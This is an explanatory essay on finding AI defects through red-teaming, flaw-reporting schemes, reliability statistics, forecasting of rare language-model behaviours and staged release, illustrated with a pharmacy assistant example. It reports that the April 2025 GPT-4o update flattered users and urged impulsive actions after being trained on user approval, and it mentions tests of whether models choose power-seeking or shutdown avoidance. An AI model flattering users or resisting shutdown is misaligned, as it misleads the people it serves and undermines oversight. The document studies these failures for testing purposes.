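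The next step is to choose the testers and the scenarios. The pharmacy might choose a pharmacist, an engineer who did not build the assistant, and someone who looks after a relative with many prescriptions. Each scenario describes a person who wants something, such as a parent asking about a child's medicine late at night or a man trying to find out which medicines his former wife takes.

The testers then talk to the assistant in these roles and adapt to its replies. When something goes wrong, they record the exact input, output and software version so that an engineer can reproduce the failure. After the repair, the team tests again, because a fix may work for one wording of a question but fail for another, or may cause a new problem.

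Giving every model the same fixed list of questions makes it easy to compare two models or two versions of the same one. But the list covers only harms its writers had in mind, as Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) point out from their experience at Microsoft in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. A red team can follow up a strange answer with a question nobody had planned. This takes much more human effort, and because two teams may find different problems in the same system, the results are a poor basis for ranking models. Developers can still add what a red team finds to their fixed tests.

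### What people and programs contribute

Programs let testers try far more inputs than they could by hand. Microsoft's team built PyRIT, a free toolkit that writes variations on a question, sends them to a system and scores the replies. The toolkit also helps testers estimate how often a failure occurs, since a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a question gets a harmful answer 2% of the time. A tester who asks it once will probably see nothing wrong, but one who asks it 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

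A tester whose record is in an unaffected format could ask about the dose 1,000 times without exposing the pharmacy's defect, because the parser processes a given record the same way every time.

Language models can judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found them less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, and asked experts to assess replies that the team could not. People are also needed to judge how a grieving user might take an answer, or whether a remark is offensive in a particular country. This work can be upsetting, so the team recommends letting testers stop when they need to and giving them mental health support.

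Who tests a system affects which problems are found. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, crowdworkers and members of the public spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce, so harder ones could go untested. Experts usually had more time, and in two cases testing lasted six or seven months before release. However, a company may choose experts who share its idea of what could go wrong.

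### Microsoft's lessons from over 100 products

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, including models and complete applications. It focused on security at first and later spent more time on harmful content. The team only looks for weaknesses, and each product's developers are responsible for fixing them.

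The lesson most relevant to unforeseen harm is to start from what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model that knows little about dangerous chemicals may not need testing for that risk. People could use the same model to write a story or summarise a patient's medical record, and a mistake in the summary could do much more damage than one in the story.

Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore advise teams to start with a possible harm and work backwards to how it could happen, instead of starting with a favourite method of attack. At the pharmacy, a team that started by trying to talk the language model out of its safety rules would probably never look at the parser. If the team started with a patient taking ten times the right dose, it would ask which parts of the system handle the dose, and the parser would be one of the first.

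This is why the advice is to test whole systems. In one operation, the team examined an AI video-processing application that included an outdated version of FFmpeg, an ordinary video program. The old version had a flaw that could have let an attacker reach internal resources. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. Tests of the AI model alone would have missed the flaw, which was in another component.

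Microsoft's team also poses as users who mean no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when an ordinary user receives it by accident than when an attacker extracts it on purpose, and they criticise AI safety research for concentrating on attackers. In one operation, they asked an image generator for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without mentioning gender, requested 50 images for each description, and counted the men and women by hand. In others, they posed as users who had lost a loved one or were thinking of harming themselves, and they are working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for judging the replies.

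The paper is the team's account of its own work, with five case studies to illustrate the lessons. It provides good evidence of the range of defects a well-funded red team can find, but little evidence of how many such a team misses. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't claim to find everything. They recommend repeated rounds of testing and repair, and say that securing AI systems will never be complete.

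### The critics' case

Governments began to rely on red-teaming before anyone had agreed on what it involved. A US executive order of October 2023 mentioned it eight times, but Feffer and colleagues criticised the order for not specifying who should take part or how they should report their findings. They examined six exercises, mostly by AI companies, and 104 research papers. The exercises ranged in scope from national security risks to "harmful" behaviour in general.

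All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. The organisers published examples of the harmful behaviour in only three, and it was often hard to tell whether anyone had dealt with it properly. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a company's own staff may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, while outsiders usually lack the power to block one. They conclude that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater", meaning that it reassures people without making them much safer.

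Developers may repair the problems well enough after red-teaming to justify a release, so a release does not prove that the exercise was for show. Feffer and colleagues worked from public documents and acknowledge that companies may do more in private. They also found that in every case the red team revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their criticism is therefore strongest when a company announces that it has red-teamed a system but does not explain what it tested or changed.

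Of the 104 research papers, 69 dealt only with risks whose seriousness people may dispute, such as hate speech or violent images. Another 19 dealt only with outputs that Feffer and colleagues consider unacceptable in any context, such as leaked private information. A tenfold dose does not fit either group well, because everybody would agree that it is dangerous but nobody can recognise it without seeing the prescription.

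Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report from the Data & Society Research Institute and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. They found that most testers just type prompts into a finished system and look for bad replies. They consider this useful but too narrow. In the armed forces and computer security, red teams also examine how an organisation works, since habits and gaps between departments can cause failures. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* likewise criticises the focus on weaknesses in models.

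Microsoft's account addresses part of this criticism. The company's red team examines complete applications, including non-AI components, and acts as ordinary users as well as attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues welcome "a healthy dose of skepticism" and agree that the field needs clearer ways to report methods and findings. But they describe tests of products and say little about the organisations that build them. A red team that examined the pharmacy as an organisation might ask who tells the engineers when a supplier changes its record format.

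### Defects that red teams find and miss

A red team usually looks for failures that an attacker or a troubled user might provoke, but many software defects affect people who are using the system normally. At the pharmacy, an ordinary question can produce a wrong dose. A red team that held 300 conversations using randomly selected real records would have about a 1.5% chance of seeing even one wrong dose.

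The table gives a rough judgement of how likely a typical red team would be to discover several defects.

| Defect | Chance of discovery | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An image generator portrays bosses as men and secretaries as women | High | A few dozen images reveal a strong pattern |
| An assistant shows one patient another patient's record | High | Testers know to try this |
| An application contains an outdated component | High if the team tests the whole application | Security specialists routinely check for this |
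| The pharmacy's parser drops a decimal point | Low | The trigger is in the record and the answer looks normal |
| Anthropic's software sends some requests to the wrong servers | Low | At first only 0.8% of requests to one model were affected |
| Health-care software predicts cost instead of illness | Low | Each patient's score looks reasonable |

Red teams are best at finding failures that a person can cause and recognise in a few conversations. They are much less likely to find defects that have a rare trigger, appear only under heavy traffic, or become visible only in the records of thousands of people. Their results can help people estimate how many kinds of failure remain unseen, but only among those that their methods could have revealed.

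A red team can improve its chances of finding flaws by playing different people. One tester at the pharmacy could act as a careless record supplier and send doses with odd spacing, unusual units or decimal points in every format the pharmacy accepts. This resembles the data tests that engineers run, but the testers would also follow each record through to the answer the patient receives and ask whether anyone would notice a mistake.

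### Bounties for bugs and bias

The public uses a system in far more ways than a red team can try. A bug bounty pays outsiders to report defects under published rules. OpenAI, for instance, rewards security researchers and invites people to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" in its systems.

Most bounty programmes grew out of computer security, and their rules still reflect this. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including the bounty channels of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All three channels accept reports of vulnerabilities in the company's own systems. Google redirects reports about content that breaks its rules, and OpenAI has a separate form for harmful content. Someone who has received a wrong answer may not know which form to use, or whether the company wants to hear about it.

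A bias bounty applies the same idea to unfair treatment. The evidence is harder to judge because a report needs to show a pattern across many results, and one picture of a male boss does not prove bias. The organisers also have to decide what counts as unfair. Outsiders sometimes need more than access to the product. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, needed a hospital's medical records to expose the bias in the health-care software.

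All these schemes depend on somebody noticing the defect. If one patient in ten noticed and complained, the pharmacy, at 2.5 wrong doses a day, would receive one complaint every four days on average. For each complaint, nine other affected patients would have said nothing. A single credible report should therefore lead staff to search the records for similar cases.

### The 2025 proposal for reporting flaws

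In 2025 Longpre and his collaborators proposed a common system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* says more than 30 researchers were involved and quotes Longpre describing the existing situation as "a little bit of the Wild West". According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), people who found a flaw either emailed a developer privately, and might hear nothing more, or publicised it on social media. Neither method ensured that anyone would fix the flaw.

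The proposal begins with a standard report form and rules for responsible testing, such as protecting users' privacy. A good form collects the details engineers need to reproduce a problem. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that these include the model, its version, the user's location, and the website or product through which they used the model. Most existing forms have a field for only the model's name or leave a blank space for the rest. Such details would have helped Anthropic separate its three bugs of 2025.

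The researchers also want companies to promise not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that companies discourage safety research through the implied threat of a ban. Losing an account can end a project, because the researcher can no longer use the system under study.

Finally, Longpre and colleagues propose a coordination centre that would pass each report to every developer whose system may have the same flaw. Systems with similar training data or designs often share weaknesses, but they found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. A person who wants to warn a dozen organisations may have to spend a day or more filling in forms, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.

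Sharing a flaw before it is repaired is risky because more people then know how to exploit it. But keeping it private does not guarantee a quick repair. Feffer and colleagues describe a case in which researchers told OpenAI that ChatGPT could reveal some of its training data. OpenAI made this less likely only after the researchers published their paper, 90 days after first reporting the flaw.

### What organisations have adopted since

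Legal protection for outside researchers has improved somewhat. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, published a standard set of promises for AI research. An organisation that adopts them agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to support the researcher if somebody else does. It also exempts researchers from some of its terms of service. Four years earlier, according to CyberScoop, the US Department of Justice had said it would stop seeking criminal charges under the main US anti-hacking law over good-faith security research.

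HackerOne's promises cover only systems that the organisation owns or controls. If the pharmacy adopted them, a researcher could safely test its parser, but the pharmacy could not give permission to probe the servers of the company that supplies its language model. HackerOne named no adopters in its announcement.

Zhu and colleagues released a working demonstration of the common report form, called FLARE-AI, in July 2026 after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. Its first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the last case, the form directs people to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Other reports require only six answers, but people who can give more detail can answer up to 30 questions.

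FLARE-AI accepts reports of every kind of flaw, from security holes to wrong answers that involve no attacker. A person can download the finished report or choose which developers, security agencies and databases should receive it. The software does not store reports centrally, which makes it less attractive to attackers looking for unrepaired flaws. At its release, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found, and their comments led to improvements in the form. Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or helps developers deal with them faster.

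The U.S. Congress's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 18 June as H.R. 9333, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology run a national programme for reporting AI flaws. The House Science Committee's summary describes the programme as voluntary and mentions common definitions and a national database of flaws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that the committee had approved several AI bills but that none had reached the House floor.

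Defects in shared components are still hard to report to everyone they affect. If the pharmacy had bought its parser from a company that also supplied 40 other pharmacies, a patient's complaint to one of them would not reach the rest. Longpre and colleagues list flaws that spread from one product to another as future work for FLARE-AI. Until then, the pharmacy would need to tell the supplier, which would need to tell its other customers.

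## Estimating the failures that testing has missed

Tests, red teams and reports from outsiders all leave some defects undiscovered. Engineers can use statistical methods to calculate an upper bound on how often a system fails or to estimate how likely the next test is to show something new, though these methods can't identify the undiscovered defects. With a language model, engineers can also forecast behaviour too rare to appear in a small test.

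### The rule of three

Suppose a team runs n independent tests, chosen at random from the situations the system will encounter, and none of them fails. If the system fails in a proportion F of those situations, each test passes with probability 1 − F, and all n pass with probability (1 − F)ⁿ.

A high failure rate would make a clean result unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

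(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − F) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When F is small, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so

F ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

If the pharmacy's team runs 3,000 test conversations and sees no wrong answers, the upper bound on the error rate is 1 in 1,000. At 50,000 conversations a day, the assistant could still give 50 wrong answers daily. The last column below gives the chance that the same number of tests would have revealed the parser's defect, which affects 1 conversation in 20,000. The formula is 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)ⁿ, where n is the number of tests.

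| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Wrong answers a day at that rate | Chance of revealing the parser's defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 500 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 14% |
| 20,000 | 1 in 6,667 | 7.5 | 63% |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 2.5 | 95% |

The assistant handles 60,000 conversations in little more than a day, but someone has to check each answer against the prescription, which would take a pharmacist 1,000 hours at one minute per answer.

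The failure rate could be far below the upper bound, or even zero, so the bound is not an estimate of the rate. It also doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. To calculate that probability, the team would have to say how likely it thought each possible failure rate was before testing. If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or roughly 1 in 630.

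### Limits of reliability testing

The rule of three requires an impractical amount of testing when a system must almost never fail. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the usual requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. To support that claim with testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

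In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to see even one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce one failure. Even then, one failure would be too few to estimate the failure rate accurately.

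Testing is more feasible for a system that makes few decisions. Butler and Finelli considered a system that receives one input a month but can process each test in a tenth of a second. Engineers could test it to the same standard in about 16 days. The pharmacy's assistant is also fairly easy to run many times. If each conversation took a second, 100 copies could finish three million conversations in under nine hours, enough to support a claim of 1 failure in a million. The main difficulty would be checking the answers.

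Engineers usually repair faults as they find them. Reliability growth models are meant to predict reliability from the rate of improvement, by fitting a curve to the record of failures and repairs. Butler and Finelli applied one such model to six experimental programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. The model predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the standard for flight, and that finding the last of these would take 340,000 years.

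Progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. After engineers remove them, the remaining faults rarely cause failures, so each repair improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units, while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running. A single customer would probably never encounter such a fault, but if 5,000 customers ran the software continuously, together they would encounter it about once a year.

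Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what someone with no prior opinion about the failure rate should conclude from a period without failures. After t₀ hours of perfect working, the probability of another t hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 perfect hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is only 9%.

Other evidence can raise confidence, but usually not by much. If a company has built n similar products and all of them met the standard, the same approach gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will. Ten successes out of ten give 92%, far less certainty than an aircraft needs.

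Engineers could also build two versions of a program and have each check the other. If the pharmacy had two parsers that each misread 1 record in 20,000, and their errors were independent, both would misread the same record once in 400 million records, or about once in 22 years. Real programs fail together more often than this because some inputs are difficult for everyone. Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written versions improved reliability in experiments, but by much less than independence would imply.

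Almost two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini judged in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that their basic argument still held. Faster computers had made very large simulated tests practical, but engineers then had to worry more about whether the test equipment and the test oracle were correct. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected people who cited them as saying that nobody could demonstrate a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They had set no fixed limit, because what engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing is practical.

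Some safety engineers refuse to assign probabilities to design faults and prefer to require good development practices. Littlewood and Strigini reply that engineers still have to decide which practices make accidents less frequent, and that this is a question about probability. Their objection matters for standards such as IEC 61508, which recommends stricter practices for more critical software. In 2011 the engineers who relied on that standard still disagreed about how reliable a system built to it was likely to be. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recommends statistical testing, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability that way.

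### Miles for a self-driving car

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report on self-driving cars for the research organisation RAND, started from the 2013 death rate on American roads, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

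Measuring the death rate takes longer than setting an upper limit on it. To know the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, because the relative uncertainty in a count shrinks with the square root of the count (1.96/√96 = 0.2). At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Injuries are much more common, so measuring their rate takes far less driving.

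| Aim | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Show that the rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Waymo, which now runs the driverless taxis of Google's parent company, had reached 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That is close to 275 million, but those miles included at least one fatal crash. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another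 vehicle hit them. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the test covers every fatal crash or only those the software could have prevented. Clubic reports that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the five metropolitan areas it studied. The company increases the human figure to allow for minor injuries that drivers don't report, but without that adjustment the reduction would still be about three-quarters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile in 50 million miles of Waymo driving from 2021 to 2024. Its results also varied by place, and in Austin Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

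Waymo gathered most of this evidence after it began carrying passengers, as Kalra and Paddock had expected. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release and would need simulations, pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence comes in. Better crash records would also help. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) quotes David Harkey, the insurance institute's president, warning that the present system for collecting crash data is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

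### Good–Turing estimation

A red team usually finds several kinds of failure and wants to know whether to keep looking. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next attempt will show a kind that nobody has seen yet:

chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of attempts

Suppose the pharmacy's red team makes 2,000 attempts and sees 14 kinds of failure exactly once each. The next attempt then has about a 14/2,000 = 0.7% chance of showing a new kind. This is because an attempt picked at random from the record has a 14 in 2,000 chance of showing a kind of failure that appears in none of the other 1,999. Making one more attempt is much like setting that one aside and looking at it last, so the chances should be similar.

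Ecologists use the same estimate when they count species, since an area where many species have turned up only once probably contains others not yet seen. Böhme brought the idea to software testing in *STADS* (2018), applying it to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to other software to make it fail. Each route through the code counts as a species. Twelve hours into one fuzzing run, the next input had about a 7 in a million chance of taking a new route. After a day, the chance had fallen to 0.8 in a million. A researcher could use such figures to decide when to stop.

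Counting the routes that inputs take through the code gives engineers an estimate even when no test has failed. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the chance that the next input will discover a new species (here, a new route) is an upper bound on the chance that it will expose an error. This bound holds only if an input that exposes an undiscovered error would also take a new route. At the pharmacy, the parser might take the same route for "2 mg" and "1.5 mg" in the faulty format. Once a test had used the first record, the estimate would not account for the error in the second.

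An estimate of 0.7% could mean one undiscovered kind of failure that happens in 0.7% of attempts, or 700 kinds that each happen once in 100,000. The estimate does not measure how serious the failures are. It also depends on how the team groups the failures it finds. If the team decides that four of the 14 rare failures are versions of one common failure, the estimate drops to 0.5%, although the assistant has not changed.

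### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Red teams repeat a question to catch occasional bad answers, and the results can also help them forecast how a model will respond to untried questions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a question's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it will show some unwanted behaviour.

When testers add more questions of the same type, the highest elicitation probability they find tends to rise in a regular way. Jones and colleagues use this pattern to predict the worst question in a much larger set:

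1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of each test question.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the top 1/n of questions, where n is the number expected after release.

The line has the form ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where a and b come from the fit. Every tenfold increase in the number of questions therefore multiplies −log₁₀ p by the same fraction, which is 0.75 in the invented example below. The first two rows come from a test of 1,000 questions, and the other two are forecasts.

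| Position of the question | −log₁₀ p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |

The researchers also forecast the share of questions whose chance of a bad answer exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one bad answer overall. The overall chance can be high even when the chance for each question is low. If each of 100,000 questions had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one would be 63%.

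To check the method, they generated 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and compared forecasts from small samples with the results for larger ones. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than collecting and judging many answers. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, including tests with as few as 100 questions, 72% were.

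The average error across those settings was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been off by factors of thousands. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they could encourage a developer to release an unsafe model. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

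In a smaller and more realistic trial, Jones and colleagues collected at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 questions. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst question would produce harmful information in more than half of its answers. They also tested whether different standing instructions would make a model choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their predictions were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 when no instructions in the small sample had made the model prefer the bad option. These were multiple-choice questions, and a model might act differently when it can write freely or use tools.

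The method is clearly useful for choosing which rare behaviours to investigate before release. But the experiments extended forecasts by at most about three orders of magnitude, while the largest services answer billions of questions a day. Checking a forecast at that scale before release would be too expensive.

The method would not help with the pharmacy's parser. For a given record, the chance that the parser drops a decimal point is either 0 or 1, and there is a 95% chance that 1,000 random conversations would include no affected record. Every estimated probability would then be zero, leaving no trend to extend. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about software in general. An engineer can often see a bridge bend before it breaks, but a program may work perfectly on one input and fail completely on the next. The method would be better suited to a fault in the language model itself,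 such as occasionally inventing a dose when the record is blank.

### When the estimates fail

All these methods can give misleadingly low figures when the tests differ from real use. If the faulty record format is half as common in the pharmacy's tests as in its real conversations, the team needs 120,000 tests instead of 60,000 for a 95% chance of finding the defect. If the tests never include the format, they can't find the defect at all. The team can add extra unusual records to find defects faster, but it can't then apply the rule of three to the combined results as if they came from ordinary patients. Jones and colleagues assume that questions after release resemble those in the test, and warn that attackers may change their approach after seeing how a model responds.

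Dependent tests also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. Suppose the pharmacy's 3,000 conversations use the records of 300 patients, with ten questions about each. The parser reads only 300 different records, so the chance of finding its defect falls from 14% to 1.5%. The upper bound on the share of records it misreads rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Red teams create a similar problem when they repeat an interesting failure. The failure no longer counts as seen exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate falls even though the team has explored nothing new.

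Each new version of a system weakens the evidence from earlier versions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and that testing alone can rule this out only after a long period without failures. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to an engineering mailing list (Derek Jones, 2025), quotes Strigini as explaining that the calculation for self-driving cars assumes that neither the vehicle nor the way people use it changes. Waymo has since entered new cities, and in May 2026 it paused its motorway service to improve how the cars handle construction sites. Its older miles are still useful evidence, but they can't support exactly the same claim about the current cars. The pharmacy would face this problem whenever it changed its parser or the supplier updated the language model. The same arithmetic would limit what it could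 learn from releasing the new version to a few users.

Finally, the upper bound of 3/n assumes that every failure would be noticed. If the checker recognises only a proportion s of wrong answers, the bound becomes 3/(n × s). With a checker that catches one wrong dose in ten, the pharmacy's 3,000 clean conversations would give a bound of 1 in 100. If the checker is given only the parser's output, it cannot detect the missing decimal point, so s is zero for that error and even a million clean conversations would put no limit on how often patients receive the wrong dose.

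## Releasing in stages, detecting harm and rolling back

Some defects will reach users however carefully a team tests, so the team also needs to limit how many people each one can harm. In a staged release, developers give a new version to a small share of users and release it to more only if nothing goes wrong. If something does, they roll back to the previous version. Staged release and rollback both depend on someone noticing the failure.

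### Shadow running

A team can try a new version on real requests before any user relies on it. In shadow running, the new version receives a copy of each request and answers it, but the user sees only the old version's answer. At the pharmacy, one day of shadow running would cover 50,000 conversations. The new version would have a 92% chance of producing at least one wrong dose that day, and no patient would see it.

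The team would still have to notice the error. If the faulty parser is new, the old version will answer 1.5 mg and the new one 15 mg. A program can flag the difference, and it should compare the doses, not the wording. As in any differential test, it will find no difference if both versions use the faulty parser.

Shadow running needs roughly twice the computing power, and it can't show how people react to the new answers because they never see them. If a new answer would confuse a patient, for example, the test won't capture the follow-up question they might have asked. Agents are even harder to run this way. One that sends emails needs a simulated email system, or every recipient will get two messages.

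### Widening the release

Suppose the pharmacy uses the new version in 1% of conversations for a week, in 10% for the next week, and in all of them after that. The last column of the table assumes, as before, that one in ten affected patients reports the error, so the first reported failure is, on average, the tenth to occur.

| Stage | Conversations | Chance of at least one wrong dose | Average wait for a report if the stage continued |
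|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for a week | 3,500 | 16% | 400 days |
| 10% for a week | 35,000 | 83% | 40 days |
| Everyone for a day | 50,000 | 92% | 4 days |

During the two trial weeks, the assistant would give about two wrong doses on average, and the chance that any patient reported one would be only about 18%, so the defect would probably reach everyone. The first report would then take four days on average, but it could take longer, since there is a 35% chance that none of the first ten affected patients would report the error.

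Staged release protects people much better against common defects. If the assistant gave a wrong dose in 1 conversation in 100, the week at 1% would produce about 35 wrong doses, and the chance of at least one report would be about 97%. A full release would produce 3,500 wrong doses in the same week.

A small first stage also makes it practical to check every answer. At one minute each, a pharmacist could check the 500 daily conversations in the 1% stage in just over eight hours. But in 84% of weeks at this stage, no wrong dose would occur, so even perfect checking would find nothing. By the rule of three, a week without a wrong dose puts an upper bound of only about 1 in 1,170 on the failure rate.

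The choice of users matters as much as their number. The first group should include patients from every record supplier, not just those from one convenient branch. Each patient should stay on one version, so that staff can trace the people affected and see problems that develop over several conversations.

### Monitors, reports and stop rules

Even at Microsoft, people rather than automated monitors were the first to report 38% of incidents in AI services. Ordinary monitors would miss the wrong doses, so the pharmacy needs one that checks the dose. A program could compare the dose in each answer with the one on the printed label, as long as the label software doesn't use the same parser. This check would catch the first failure, which would come after about ten hours on average at full release.

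User reports can also arrive sooner if they are easy to make. A button marked "This dose looks wrong" could send the conversation straight to a pharmacist. If half the affected patients used it, the average wait at full release would fall from four days to about 19 hours. But the button would not help the many patients who would not know that the dose was wrong.

The team should decide before the release which results will stop it, because people who have spent months preparing a launch may otherwise explain away a bad sign. Suppose patients normally complain about 1% of conversations, which would mean 35 complaints in the first week, and the team agrees to stop the release if there are 50. Chance alone would trigger this rule in about 1% of weeks. The parser's defect would add only about 0.02 complaints to the weekly total, so the rule would almost certainly miss it.

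The pharmacy therefore needs a separate rule for serious errors, under which a single confirmed wrong dose stops the release. It should also name someone who can stop the release without asking permission, and set rules for handling missing evidence. If the dose monitor was off for three days, for example, those days should not count towards the trial.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The overly agreeable GPT-4o update got past OpenAI's tests, expert reviewers and a trial with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

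The sycophancy came from training, in which OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so the new reward probably made the model more sycophantic. The model's memory of earlier conversations also made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

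Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions that involve no real users. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

Some of the company's expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about changes in its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not asked the testers to look for it, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. The company decided to rely on the favourable numbers despite the testers' doubts.

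The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to quickly reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. The update rewarded answers that users approved of, and the test also measured approval, so a model that had learned to flatter people could do well on both. More users would have made the approval rate more precise, but the test still would not have shown why people approved or whether the advice was good for them a month later. OpenAI admitted that it had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT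 change over time.

A slower release might have helped more. OpenAI's two days of monitoring began after the update had reached everyone. If it had paused the release at 1%, about five million weekly users would have had the update, probably enough for the same complaints to appear while the other 99% still had the old version.

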